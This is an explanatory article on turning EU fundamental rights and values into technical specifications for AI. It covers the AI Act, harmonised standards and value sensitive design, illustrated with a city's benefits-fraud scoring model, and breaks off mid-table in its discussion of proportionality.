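# Value-sensitive design of AI and the difficulty of turning fundamental rights and European values into technical specifications

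## What did the draft AI Act ask engineers to do with rights and values?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union law that sets conditions for selling and using AI systems in the EU. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal (the draft Act) in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a revised text (the Act) in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The law aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and for risky systems it does this mainly through requirements that a product must meet before it goes on sale. Somebody therefore has to turn a right, such as the right to non-discrimination, into something an engineer can build and an inspector can check. Designers had worked on a similar problem since the 1990s under the name value sensitive design, a method for taking human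 values into account throughout the design of a technology.

Suppose a city pays housing and income benefits but can investigate only a small share of the applications it receives. It wants a model that scores every application and picks the ones its inspectors should look into. Accurate picks save public money, but mistakes send inspectors to people who have done nothing wrong, perhaps more often in some neighbourhoods than in others, and may delay money that those people need for rent. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview of the law, gives a similar example in which it is hard to tell whether a system has put an applicant for a public benefit at an unfair disadvantage, because nobody can find out why the system reached its result.

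The city's supplier needs a technical specification, a written statement of what the system must do or be. It must be precise enough for someone who did not design the system to check whether the system complies. A requirement to "store each score with the date and the version of the model" is precise enough, but a requirement to "respect human dignity" is not yet.

The supplier also needs an objective function, the quantity that engineers build or train a system to make as large or as small as possible. Engineers often code each past investigation as 1 if inspectors found an overpayment and 0 if they found none, then train the model to minimise the average squared gap between that code and the model's score. A file with no overpayment found adds 0.81 to the total if its score is 0.9, but only 0.01 if its score is 0.1. The sum has no term for privacy or for the applicant's chance to contest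 the result, so neither affects training unless someone adds it or constrains the system in another way.

### Fundamental rights and European values in EU law

Fundamental rights are the legally binding rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has had the same legal value as the EU treaties since 2009. The Charter binds EU institutions, as well as member states and their cities when they implement EU law. People can rely on it in court, and judges can annul an EU law or set aside a national rule that breaches it. Most Charter rights can be limited if the limit passes a proportionality test, which means it must be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim.

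The *Explanatory Memorandum* to the European Commission's draft Act lists the Charter rights that AI could harm through its opacity, complexity, dependence on data and autonomous behaviour. Several bear directly on the benefits model: human dignity (Article 1), private life and personal data (Articles 7 and 8), non-discrimination (Article 21), the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial (Article 47), and the presumption of innocence (Article 48). The list also includes freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, the rights of the child and environmental protection. The Commission had already balanced rights against one another before any engineer saw the text. It acknowledged that its proposal would restrict two Charter rights, the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of art and science, and argued that the restrictions went no further than necessary.

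European values are the founding values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union: dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. Dignity and equality also appear in the Charter, but the two texts differ in legal force. Article 2 does not set out who may claim what from whom. Article 7 provides a dedicated political procedure for a serious breach of these values, in which the other governments decide whether to suspend some of a member state's rights, which can include its vote in the Council. A benefit applicant who took the city to court over the model would rely on Charter articles and data protection law, though her lawyer might cite Article 2 to help the court interpret them.

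*Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) defends that use of the values. It argues that the Act's commitment to the Charter does not guarantee that someone will enforce every right in it. Member states have given the EU limited powers, and it remains controversial how far the EU, as opposed to national constitutions, should protect fundamental rights. The paper therefore proposes interpreting the rights in the light of Article 2. This may well help a judge, but it helps the supplier's engineers less, because "democracy" or "the rule of law" is even harder to turn into a testable statement than "non-discrimination" is.

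The draft AI Act's first objective was to ensure that AI systems "are safe and respect existing law on fundamental rights and Union values". Union values mattered most visibly in the list of banned practices. The Commission justified these bans on the grounds that the practices were contrary to those values.

### Human-centric AI in the 2019 guidelines

The Commission had a more practical source than the Charter in the guidelines of its High-Level Expert Group on AI. It set up the group in 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group presented the guidelines in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. It used "human-centric AI" to mean AI that serves as a means to people's welfare and freedom. In the 2021 memorandum, the phrase has a narrower, more legal meaning, which is that people should be able to trust others to use the technology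 safely and lawfully, with respect for fundamental rights.

The guidelines descend from the abstract to the concrete. At the top stands the idea that trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. From fundamental rights the group drew four ethical principles, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means roughly that people can understand what a system does and why. Below the principles come seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) explains along these lines:

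- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the system respects privacy, and its operators look after the quality of the data and control access to it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, can trace its decisions and get an explanation suited to them.
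- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities, and its makers involve the people it affects.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the makers consider society at large, future generations and other living beings.
- Accountability: someone answers for the results, auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people can obtain redress.

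In July 2020, after a pilot involving more than 350 organisations, the group added a checklist for developers and deployers to assess themselves. Such a checklist prompts the city's supplier to consider whether its data could be biased, but it does not specify how much bias is too much.

The guidelines were voluntary, like many codes before them. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* cites a count of at least 84 such initiatives. Critics called many of them "ethics washing", meaning that they advertised moral commitments that had no influence on the product. With the draft Act, the Commission tried to make part of the expert group's list binding.

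### How the draft Act worked

The draft Act sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, including subliminal manipulation likely to cause harm and social scoring by public authorities. It allowed high-risk systems if they met set requirements and passed a check before sale. It placed almost no requirements on the rest, apart from transparency duties such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Commission now counts systems with transparency duties as a separate level, making four levels of risk in total.

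Under the draft, a system's risk class depended on its intended purpose as well as its technical function. A scoring algorithm was minimal-risk when it filtered spam but could be high-risk when it ranked people who had asked for help with their rent. A system could be classed as high-risk in two ways. It could be a safety component in a product for which EU law already required an outside check, such as certain machines or medical devices. Or it could have one of the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, which mainly affected fundamental rights. The list included systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model that selects applications for investigation feeds into such decisions, so the city should expect it to count as high-risk.

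High-risk systems had to meet essential requirements, broad legal duties whose technical detail is left to standards. Articles 9 to 15 covered these subjects:

| Article | Subject |
|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management system |
| 10 | Data and data governance |
| 11 | Technical documentation |
| 12 | Record-keeping |
| 13 | Transparency and information for users |
| 14 | Human oversight |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

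The Commission derived the draft Act's requirements from the expert group's guidelines. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the two sets as closely aligned, though they match less closely in places. Oversight, transparency and robustness each got an article. Non-discrimination and privacy were covered chiefly through the rules on data, while existing equality and data protection law continued to apply. Societal and environmental well-being got no article among these requirements, and the Commission left it largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

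The seven articles state duties without figures. The Commission wrote that the precise solutions could come from standards, from other technical specifications, or from the provider's own engineering knowledge. It saw this freedom as an advantage, because the state of the art changes. In practice the first of these options carries a legal reward that the others mostly lack. It works as follows:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for particular requirements.
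2. A technical committee drafts them, and the national standards organisations vote.
3. The Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal if it is satisfied that the text covers the legal requirement. The document is then a harmonised standard.
4. Whoever follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity: the authorities take the product to meet the requirement that the standard covers.

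Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a supplier that uses its own method has to show without the help of a standard that the method satisfies the law.

Before selling a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE marking, a manufacturer's claim that its product complies with EU rules. For most uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Certain biometric systems require outside assessors. Industry had wanted something close to this. In the Commission's 2020 consultation, more than half of those who gave a view on enforcement, especially business associations, favoured self-assessment before sale combined with official enforcement afterwards.

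### Product safety applied to rights

All of these instruments already existed. Since the 1980s the EU has regulated many products by writing broad safety aims into law and letting standards committees supply the measurements. This works well for toys, because a committee can decide how small a part must be before a young child might choke on it, and a laboratory can measure the part. The draft Act was new in applying the same method to fundamental rights as well as physical harm.

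The choice also had a legal reason. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so the Commission based the draft Act mainly on the EU's power over the internal market (Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union). It argued that some governments were already considering their own AI rules and that 27 different sets would split the market. The draft therefore made protecting rights a condition for selling a product.

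This benefits the person who applies to the city. The Charter binds the city but mostly does not directly bind the software company that built the model. The draft Act gave the company its own duties, which applied before anyone was harmed. A court case comes only after the harm, and only if the applicant suspects that a model singled her out.

The comparison with toys fails because toy safety and discrimination can't be measured in the same way. A toy part is the same size in every home, but whether the model's use of household composition amounts to discrimination depends on the city's reasons, the alternatives it had and what happens to the people it investigates. The company knows little of this when it signs its declaration. The draft Act avoided part of the problem by regulating means: documentation, logs, data quality and oversight. The Commission expected testing, risk management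 and human oversight to benefit rights by reducing erroneous and biased decisions. It also described the requirements as "already state-of-the-art for many diligent operators", which is easy to believe of logs and documentation but much less obvious for judging whether a system's remaining risk to a right is acceptable.

### From the draft Act to the Omnibus

Parliament and the Council kept this design. They added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and required certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. Under the Act, the software company is the provider because it develops the system or places it on the market, and the city is the deployer because it uses the system. A city that built its own model would be both provider and deployer.

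The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first bans have applied since February 2025. The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the standards were late. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline maintained by the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, and the standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025.

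The legislators responded with an amending law, the Omnibus. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, *AI Act* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators attributed the delay to missing standards and guidance and to the slow appointment of national authorities. They maintained that the changes would not lower protection.

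Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, so a provider could in principle have used its own engineering judgement to comply with Articles 9 to 15 in August 2026. But the legislators concluded that starting without the standards would put effective application at risk and raise costs too much. Their conclusion is fairly strong evidence that most providers could not work out what to build from the essential requirements as written.

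The Omnibus also clarified a grace period under which a provider that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the new date may keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by a separate, later deadline even if their design hasn't changed. A company can therefore sell the city a benefits model before December 2027 without yet meeting the essential requirements, although the Charter and data protection law bind the city from the first day of use.

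## How does value sensitive design turn a value into a requirement?

While the harmonised standards are missing, the city's supplier has to work out for itself what a right requires of its software. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed in the 1990s, is a procedure for doing this. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, cites a 1997 book edited by Friedman as an early demonstration of how designers could deal with privacy, bias and human agency in computer systems.

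Value sensitive design starts from the view that technology is not neutral. A design makes some actions easy and others difficult, so it affects which values people can realise when they use it. Critics answer that users decide what happens. In *Design for values*, Ibo van de Poel (2024), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, partly agrees, arguing that design choices do not settle how people will use a system but do limit what they can do with it. He uses "design for values" as an umbrella term for value sensitive design and related approaches, such as privacy by design.

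### Conceptual, empirical and technical investigations

A team using value sensitive design carries out three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, it works out who the system affects, which values are at stake and what they mean. In the empirical investigation, it questions and observes the people concerned. In the technical investigation, it examines how existing or planned features help or hinder the values, and builds alternatives.

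Direct stakeholders interact with the system. In the city, these are the inspectors who receive the selected files and the managers who read the statistics. Indirect stakeholders don't interact with the system, but it affects them: the applicants, their children, a landlord waiting for the rent, and the taxpayers who fund the benefits. A software project that interviews only its users would miss the applicants, who have the most to lose.

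For the benefits model, the work could go as follows:

1. The team lists the stakeholders, asks what each could gain or lose, and writes a working definition of each value involved.
2. It interviews applicants whom the city has investigated before, and watches inspectors at work. It may learn that applicants mind an unexplained delay more than they mind the use of their data.
3. It tests the planned screen, which sorts files by score, and notices that inspectors treat the people at the top as guilty. It builds a version that shows the selected files in random order without scores.
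4. It goes back to the applicants and inspectors with the new version, which may reveal a conflict that nobody had seen, such as inspectors who now have no idea what to look for.

The order can vary, and the investigations are supposed to correct one another. In a small, early example of the method, Friedman and two colleagues redesigned how the Mozilla web browser handled cookies in 2002. They divided informed consent into parts, including disclosure, comprehension and voluntary agreement, and added a panel that showed cookies as websites set them.

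The team also needs a way to decide which values to consider. Friedman and colleagues published a list of thirteen for information systems, including privacy, freedom from bias, autonomy, accountability, courtesy and calmness. Other researchers prefer to identify values by consulting stakeholders. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, argue that a list can omit a value that matters in a particular place, while stakeholders may fail to express an important value or the team may fail to invite the right people. They recommend starting an AI project with a list made for AI, such as the four principles of the Commission's expert group, and adding the values that stakeholders raise.

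The Value Sensitive Design Lab's overview, *About VSD*, also distinguishes the designers' own values from the stakeholders' values and from those the technology explicitly supports. This distinction is useful in the city, where a project team under pressure to save money may write "efficiency" into the design without recording whose value it was.

### The value hierarchy

These investigations produce a definition of privacy and interview notes, but not yet a specification. In 2013, Van de Poel proposed the value hierarchy, a chart with three levels, to turn such findings into a specification. At the top is a value, such as privacy. Below it are norms, which state what respecting or promoting the value requires or forbids in a particular setting. At the bottom are design requirements, which engineers can build. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a practical guide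 to making such charts, takes autonomy as its example and derives a norm against steering users' decisions. One resulting design requirement is that the system always shows the different options.

Two relations connect the levels. Going down, a norm specifies a value by adding content for one setting. Going up, the designer adopts a requirement for the sake of a norm, and the norm for the sake of a value. A team can therefore also build the chart from the bottom, by asking what an existing feature is for. If nobody can answer, either the feature does not belong in the design or somebody has left a value unstated.

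Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for human rights in AI*, distinguish four meanings of "for the sake of". A lower element can be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that enables it without contributing directly, or something that removes an obstacle to it. They also stress that lower elements do not follow deductively from higher ones, so someone can accept that privacy matters and reject every norm below it without contradicting herself. They see the chart's main use as showing people exactly where they disagree.

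### Privacy in the benefits model

A designer who starts with privacy, which Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter protect, first has to define it. Van de Poel finds at least three definitions in the moral and legal literature. If privacy means secrecy, the system should collect as little data as possible and delete it early. If it means control, people should decide who receives which data, so the system needs a consent screen and a record of their choices. If it means contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea, information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. Most people, for example, are content for their doctor to have their medical records but not for their employer to have them.

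Defining privacy as control over one's data suits the city poorly, because a person who needs money for rent can hardly refuse to share it, and EU data protection law rarely treats consent as free when a public authority asks for it. The designer picks contextual integrity because applicants expect the benefits office to read their claim but not their children's school records. A colleague who preferred secrecy could reasonably answer that the most private model uses hardly any personal data, and that the city could just as well pick applications at random.

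The designer then writes norms and requirements. Each row below contains choices that a competent colleague could have made differently.

| Norm | Requirement | Check | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses only what applicants gave for their claim | The software reads only the fields on a published list | An auditor compares the list with the fields the software reads | Allow tax records too, since applicants expect the city to verify their income |
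| Only people who handle a file learn its score | The system shows a score only to the assigned inspector, and logs each viewing | A tester logs in as another inspector and tries to open the score | Hide scores from all inspectors and tell them only which files to examine |
| A score serves one decision and then disappears | The software deletes each score 90 days after the city closes the application | A database search finds no older scores | Keep scores for years, so that applicants can contest them |

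The checks show whether the supplier built what the second column describes, but not whether the first column is a good interpretation of privacy. The 90-day figure does not follow from the norm, which 60 or 180 days would fit equally well. The designer had to pick a number because a database needs one. A system could also pass every check and still intrude on privacy. For example, a model may in effect guess that an applicant secretly lives with a partner from rent, household size and previous addresses, which are all on the permitted list.

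The four meanings of "for the sake of" help to sort the second row. Restricting who can open a score is a means to confidentiality. Logging each viewing only enables a supervisor to notice an inspector who looks up his neighbours, so it achieves nothing if no supervisor reads the log.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven turn privacy into requirements for a setting where people can refuse the use of their data. They break privacy down into the norms of informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. For consent they require an explicit opt-in, and for confidentiality they require homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them. The city could use the same encryption, but an opt-in would defeat a system meant to find people who have claimed too much.

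The third row also conflicts with the right to an effective remedy. If an applicant challenges her investigation after six months, the city will have deleted the score, which weakens that right. Van de Poel lists four ways of handling such a conflict. The team can convert both values to a common scale and look for the best total, set a minimum for each, specify one of them differently, or invent a design that removes the conflict.

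Respecification works fairly well here. The designer replaces "disappears" with "serves no other purpose" and moves old scores into an archive that staff may open only for a complaint, a court case or an audit. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts Van de Poel's example of invention, which comes from Dutch water engineering. Engineers first planned to dam the Oosterschelde estuary, which would have protected the land but destroyed the saltwater ecosystem. After fishermen and environmental groups objected, the engineers built a barrier that closes only in severe weather.

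### Charter rights at the top of the chart

Aizenberg and van den Hoven want designers to put the values behind the Charter at the top of the hierarchy. Dignity comes first. Freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life are below it and support it, and the Charter's more specific provisions come next. The team then works down the hierarchy with the stakeholders, using the three investigations.

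Dignity is a good test because it seemed impossible to specify. The roadmap starts from violations of dignity, which the philosopher Moshe Halbertal sorts into humiliating people, treating them as mere means, and refusing to acknowledge what they have to contribute. Humiliation includes being helpless when faced with a decision one cannot understand. For the city, this suggests a norm that anyone under investigation should be able to understand the investigation and respond to it. One possible requirement is that the first letter explain in plain language why the person was selected and name an official who can halt the investigation. An inspector can check a letter for both, although human dignity involves more than such a letter can provide.

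That requirement deliberately concerns the organisation more than the software. Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat working practices as part of the design, and they recommend separating an activity's goal from the practice around it before automating any of it. A university that replaces its study advisers with software may produce good timetables but lose the conversations in which students admit to being anxious. Likewise, an experienced caseworker who phones an applicant about an odd figure may clear up an honest mistake before it leads to an investigation.

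The roadmap deliberately treats rights as moral values and sets aside how courts interpret them. Aizenberg and van den Hoven see this as an advantage because it lets stakeholders ask for more than the law requires. But a team could also end up with less than the law requires if it reads "equality" more narrowly than a court does, so the supplier would still need a lawyer to compare the bottom of the chart with the case law.

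### Systems that learn

Umbrello and van de Poel changed the method because engineers do not write all of an AI system's behaviour. They give the example of a tax department that trains a neural network to select returns for extra scrutiny, which is close to the city's case. A designer using the traditional method to prevent bias would exclude ethnicity as an input, and also postal codes, because they can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still learn a biased rule from skewed examples or from a combination of inputs that look harmless. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent, because nobody intended or foresaw it, and opaque, because inspecting the network may not reveal it. A system can therefore lose, or "disembody", a value that its designers built in.

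They make three changes:

- As norms in the hierarchy they use seven existing principles from work on AI for social good. These include testing a system in small steps, protecting it against people who manipulate its inputs, and explaining it in terms that suit the recipient.
- They separate values that a design promotes from values that it respects, and take the promoted ones from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.
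- They extend the process over the system's whole life, so that the team keeps monitoring and redesigns when something goes wrong.

A value to be promoted becomes a criterion that the system should meet as far as possible, while a value to be respected usually becomes a constraint that every acceptable design must satisfy. For the city, engineers would first discard every model that reads a forbidden field or wrongly sends inspectors to one neighbourhood far more often than to another. They would then choose the remaining model that finds the most overpayments. Umbrello and van de Poel also mention adding fairness to the objective function, which can give a different result. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in detected overpayments can outweigh an increase in unfairness, whereas a constraint rules out that trade-off. With either method, engineers must still decide where to set the limit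 or the weight.

The case for lifelong monitoring holds even if the model does not learn while in use. The city may well train its model, freeze it and replace it once a year. Each replacement can bring new bias, partly because inspectors find overpayments only where they look, so one year's selections shape the next year's training data. Rents and households also change while the model is frozen.

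### IEEE 7000 and standards for values

The freedom that value sensitive design gives a team is a drawback for a company that must prove what it did. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe a demand for a clear workflow in which others can trace each system feature back to a value. The engineering association IEEE published a standard with such a workflow, IEEE 7000, in 2021. The International Organization for Standardization has since adopted it under the number 24748-7000.

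A team that follows the standard first describes the planned system, its setting and its stakeholders. It then looks for harms and benefits from several ethical perspectives, considering the system's consequences, its effect on people's character and the duties it touches. The team groups and ranks the resulting values. AI4People Institute's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* describes the next step, in which people's concerns and existing legal principles together become "ethical value requirements" that engineers translate into system requirements. The engineers assess the risk to each value and keep a register as they go. An auditor could use that register to trace the access log in the benefits model back to the concern that led to it.

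IEEE 7000 standardises the procedure and leaves the outcome open. Two suppliers could both follow it if they documented their reasons, even if one deleted scores after 90 days and the other after five years. Following it does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the Act, because it is not a harmonised standard, which has to come from a European standards body.

A committee that wanted to standardise the outcomes would need agreement on the values. *Governing Through Standards* (Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas, 2024) discusses harmonised standards for AI in connection with European values. Agreement is harder to reach in international committees, whose standards Europe often adopts, because experts from the EU, the United States and China work on the same texts. A minimum that all of them accept would probably fall below what the Charter requires on some points, and the European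 committee would then have to add the rest.

### Whether the method needs an ethical theory

Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that value sensitive design has no ethical theory of its own. Interviews show what people value, but not whether they should value it. Without a theory, she argued, a team has no principled way to separate moral values from preferences, or to decide which value takes priority when values conflict. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren later agreed and proposed that teams add a mid-level theory, a set of principles that is more concrete than a general doctrine such as utilitarianism and that people with different philosophies could share.

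Van de Poel replies that other critics have accused the method of the opposite fault, assuming universal values. He concludes that designers work among people who disagree about morality, so the method should not commit to one theory. This is a good reason for the method to stay open, but it leaves the designer of the benefits model with a conflict and no rule for settling it. In the EU, the law fills part of this gap, because the Charter lists rights that the city may not drop and courts can overrule a designer who gets the balance wrong.

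Stakeholders may also want something that rights forbid, and the law is the best answer to this problem too. For example, residents at a workshop might ask the city to concentrate on applicants born abroad. Van de Poel argues that teams cannot accept stakeholders' values without examining them. Some people consider it important to treat others differently because of race or gender, but that does not make discrimination a moral value. He proposes that participants examine the reasons for each value together, rather than leave the decision to the designers or their clients. In the city's case, the ban on discrimination would rule out the residents' request before any such discussion began.

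Power causes a subtler difficulty, because the strongest participants in a negotiation may get a design that they accept but that is still morally unacceptable. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* treats accounting for power as an unresolved challenge for the method. For example, an applicant whose rent depends on the city has good reason to keep quiet in the city's workshop. A value sensitive design technique called "value dams and flows" gives some protection, since designers leave out a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose even if most people like it, but it works only if the opponents take part and speak.

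### Ethical principles and Charter rights

A team that begins with ethical principles may also miss the rights that a court would apply. *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection* (Moraes, 2026) matches the seven requirements of the Commission's expert group with articles of the Charter. Moraes offers the result as a draft and does not aim for completeness. The last column below adds what each match would give a benefit applicant.

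| Expert group's requirement | Charter rights that Moraes links to it | Use to a benefit applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Dignity, ban on slavery and forced labour, freedoms, right to vote (1, 5, 6–19, 39–40) | Dignity applies, but no article gives a general right to human supervision of a machine |
| Technical robustness and safety | Integrity of the person, working conditions, consumer protection (3, 31, 38) | Little, if a faulty score costs her time and money |
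| Privacy and data governance | Private life, personal data (7, 8) | A direct match |
| Transparency | Expression and information, access to documents (11, 42) | Article 42 covers documents of EU bodies, not of cities |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Equality and justice rights (20–26, 47–50) | A direct match on discrimination; the right to a remedy is here too |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Solidarity rights (27–38) | Article 34 concerns social and housing assistance, under EU and national rules |
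| Accountability | Good administration, ombudsman (41, 43) | Both articles address EU bodies |

The mismatch has practical consequences. The expert group put redress under accountability, but the accountability row lists no Charter article the applicant could rely on against her city. Her right to an effective remedy appears under fairness, where a team focused on bias statistics could easily overlook it. The Charter's right to social and housing assistance falls under societal well-being, which the Commission left largely to voluntary codes.

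Moraes lists four further weaknesses of designing from ethics: ethical theories compete, nobody enforces them, no institution can end a dispute between them, and they offer no settled procedure when values clash, whereas courts have the proportionality test. He prefers legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's concept of "legal protection by design", which aims to build technology so that people can exercise their legal rights and courts can do their work. Hildebrandt distinguishes this from writing the law into code so that compliance becomes automatic, which would leave nothing to contest.

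Moraes's example is the cookie banner. The software gives visitors a choice, but data protection authorities still have to decide whether a given banner deceives visitors. For the benefits model, a designer with the same aim would preserve the evidence a judge would need and give an official the power to set a score aside. This improves the top of the value hierarchy, because the starting point is now binding and a court can correct mistakes. The lower steps remain as open as before, because somebody still has to decide what that evidence is and how long to keep it.

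### Use in real projects

Much of the literature on value sensitive design discusses the method without building anything. Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, identified 229 publications from 1996 to 2016 and obtained 219. They found none of the three investigations in 106 of these. Another 63 only analysed values, 22 contributed individual techniques, and 11 proposed extensions. The remaining 17, about 8 percent, developed technology with the complete method.

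Even these 17 often left out parts that the theory treats as essential:

| What the project reported | Projects out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Technical measures to address the values | 17 |
| Empirical methods that others could reproduce | 11 |
| Possible tensions between values | 7 |
| Going back and forth between investigations | 4 |
| A specific or reproducible way of finding stakeholders | 3 |

Only one project offered a structured method for dealing with tensions, the dams and flows technique, though projects may have done more than they reported. The projects included travel aids for blind people, a tool for parents to monitor teenagers and a system for sharing knowledge at work. None built a model that scores citizens for a public authority, so the review provides little evidence of how the method would handle the city's problem.

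There is less evidence on AI. Umbrello and van de Poel illustrated their version of the method with Corona Datenspende, an app through which Germany's public health institute collected pulse, sleep and activity data from volunteers in 2020. They pointed out that someone might re-identify users despite the pseudonyms, and that data by postal code could lead to discrimination against whole areas. They also criticised the launch of the app without small trials first. But they applied the method after the release, so the case cannot show that the method improves a system. Several risks they discuss, such as people turning off their phones to hide whom they met, apply to contact-tracing apps, but Corona Datenspende did not trace contacts.

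Van de Poel wrote in 2024 that there were few good examples of projects that handled several values from start to finish and then systematically evaluated the result. He also knew of no good method for validating that a design embeds the values its makers intended. In *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen asked how to implement and validate public values in government AI. In February 2026, CAIS's *Designing Value-Sensitive AI* announced a guide by Christina Cociancig and Hendrik Heuer, who want AI developers to apply value sensitive design more methodically and transparently.

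## Can a fundamental right be written as a rule or a formula?

It is a legal question whether a system that meets every requirement in a value hierarchy also respects the right at the top. Some lawyers and computer scientists have therefore tried to write the legal test itself as a rule, a formula or a program.

A rule is the simplest of these. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003) uses a murder case to show the logic of applying a rule. Whoever commits murder goes to prison for life. Whoever kills treacherously commits murder, and whoever kills by knowingly exploiting a victim's defenceless state kills treacherously. Killing a sleeping person who has taken no special precautions counts as exploiting that state. If the accused did this, the life sentence follows by logic, because each step links a legal term to a more concrete one until the last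 matches the facts.

A computer can apply a rule if a chain of definitions connects its terms to recorded data. A benefits office already uses many such rules, such as an income limit above which an applicant receives nothing. Charter rights usually lack these definitions, and no agreed chain leads from "respect for private life" to a list of database fields. Lawyers call such terms open-textured because they are clear in typical cases but uncertain in borderline ones. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider some openness necessary because rights have to apply to situations and technologies that nobody foresaw. They add that data protection and equality laws often leave the details to judges, who decide afterwards on the facts of each case. It is therefore difficult to turn such laws into general standards that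 engineers can apply beforehand.

### Absolute rights, limits and the essence of a right

Some Charter rights are absolute. No public interest can justify violating human dignity or inflicting torture or degrading treatment. This makes absolute rights seem well suited to a fixed rule, but someone still has to recognise a violation. One common test is whether a person has become a mere object for other people's goals. Every scoring model sorts people by numbers, so the test needs a further criterion to separate acceptable from degrading scoring. Orwat and colleagues find that nobody has yet developed the idea of dignity enough to guide risk assessment or design.

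The law may limit most other rights. Article 52(1) of the Charter, in the text that the European Union (2012) published in its Official Journal, sets these conditions for a limit:

- A law provides for it.
- It respects the essence of the right.
- It genuinely serves an objective of general interest that the EU recognises, or protects the rights of others.
- It is necessary and proportionate.

The essence of a right is the core that no limit may touch. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a Commission decision that allowed companies to send personal data to the United States. American authorities had general access to the content of people's communications, which violated the essence of the right to private life. People also had no legal means to see or correct their data, which violated the essence of the right to an effective remedy.

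A supplier could turn this into a fixed rule, such as "never read the content of private messages". The rule would be sensible but catch only the most serious violations. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the same court examined a directive that required telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's communications, but not the content. The court found that the directive left the essence of the right intact, but still declared it invalid because it went further than necessary. *Concept of Essence of Fundamental Rights in the EU Legal Order* also describes how hard it is to define the essence and to distinguish a violation of it from an unjustified but ordinary interference.

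Protection also varies between countries. A Charter right that corresponds to one in the European Convention on Human Rights has at least the same meaning as the Convention right. But Article 52 also requires courts to interpret some rights in harmony with the member states' constitutional traditions, and to take full account of national laws and practices where the Charter refers to them. Orwat and colleagues note that national constitutions differ in how they define and rank dignity. German courts have derived from dignity and the free development of personality a right to "informational self-determination", often understood as control over one's own data. A supplier that sells one benefits model in several countries may therefore need more than one specification.

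### The proportionality test

The last condition in Article 52(1) takes the most work to apply. Courts usually begin by asking whether a measure has a legitimate aim. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, Alexy uses decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to explain the three steps that follow.

A measure is suitable if it promotes its aim at all. A German law required falconers to pass a shooting exam to get a licence. The court struck the requirement down because shooting skills do not help anyone hunt properly with a falcon. Few laws fail at this step, since most promote their aim at least a little.

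A measure is necessary if no less restrictive one would work equally well. German authorities banned sweets made of puffed rice, such as Easter rabbits, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. A label would have protected shoppers just as well, so the ban was unnecessary.

The final step, proportionality in the narrower sense, is balancing. The court asks whether the aim is important enough to justify the harm to the right.

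For the benefits model, the test could look like this:

| Step | Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Does the city want to recover money, deter fraud or correct honest mistakes? | A political decision, which may change after the purchase |
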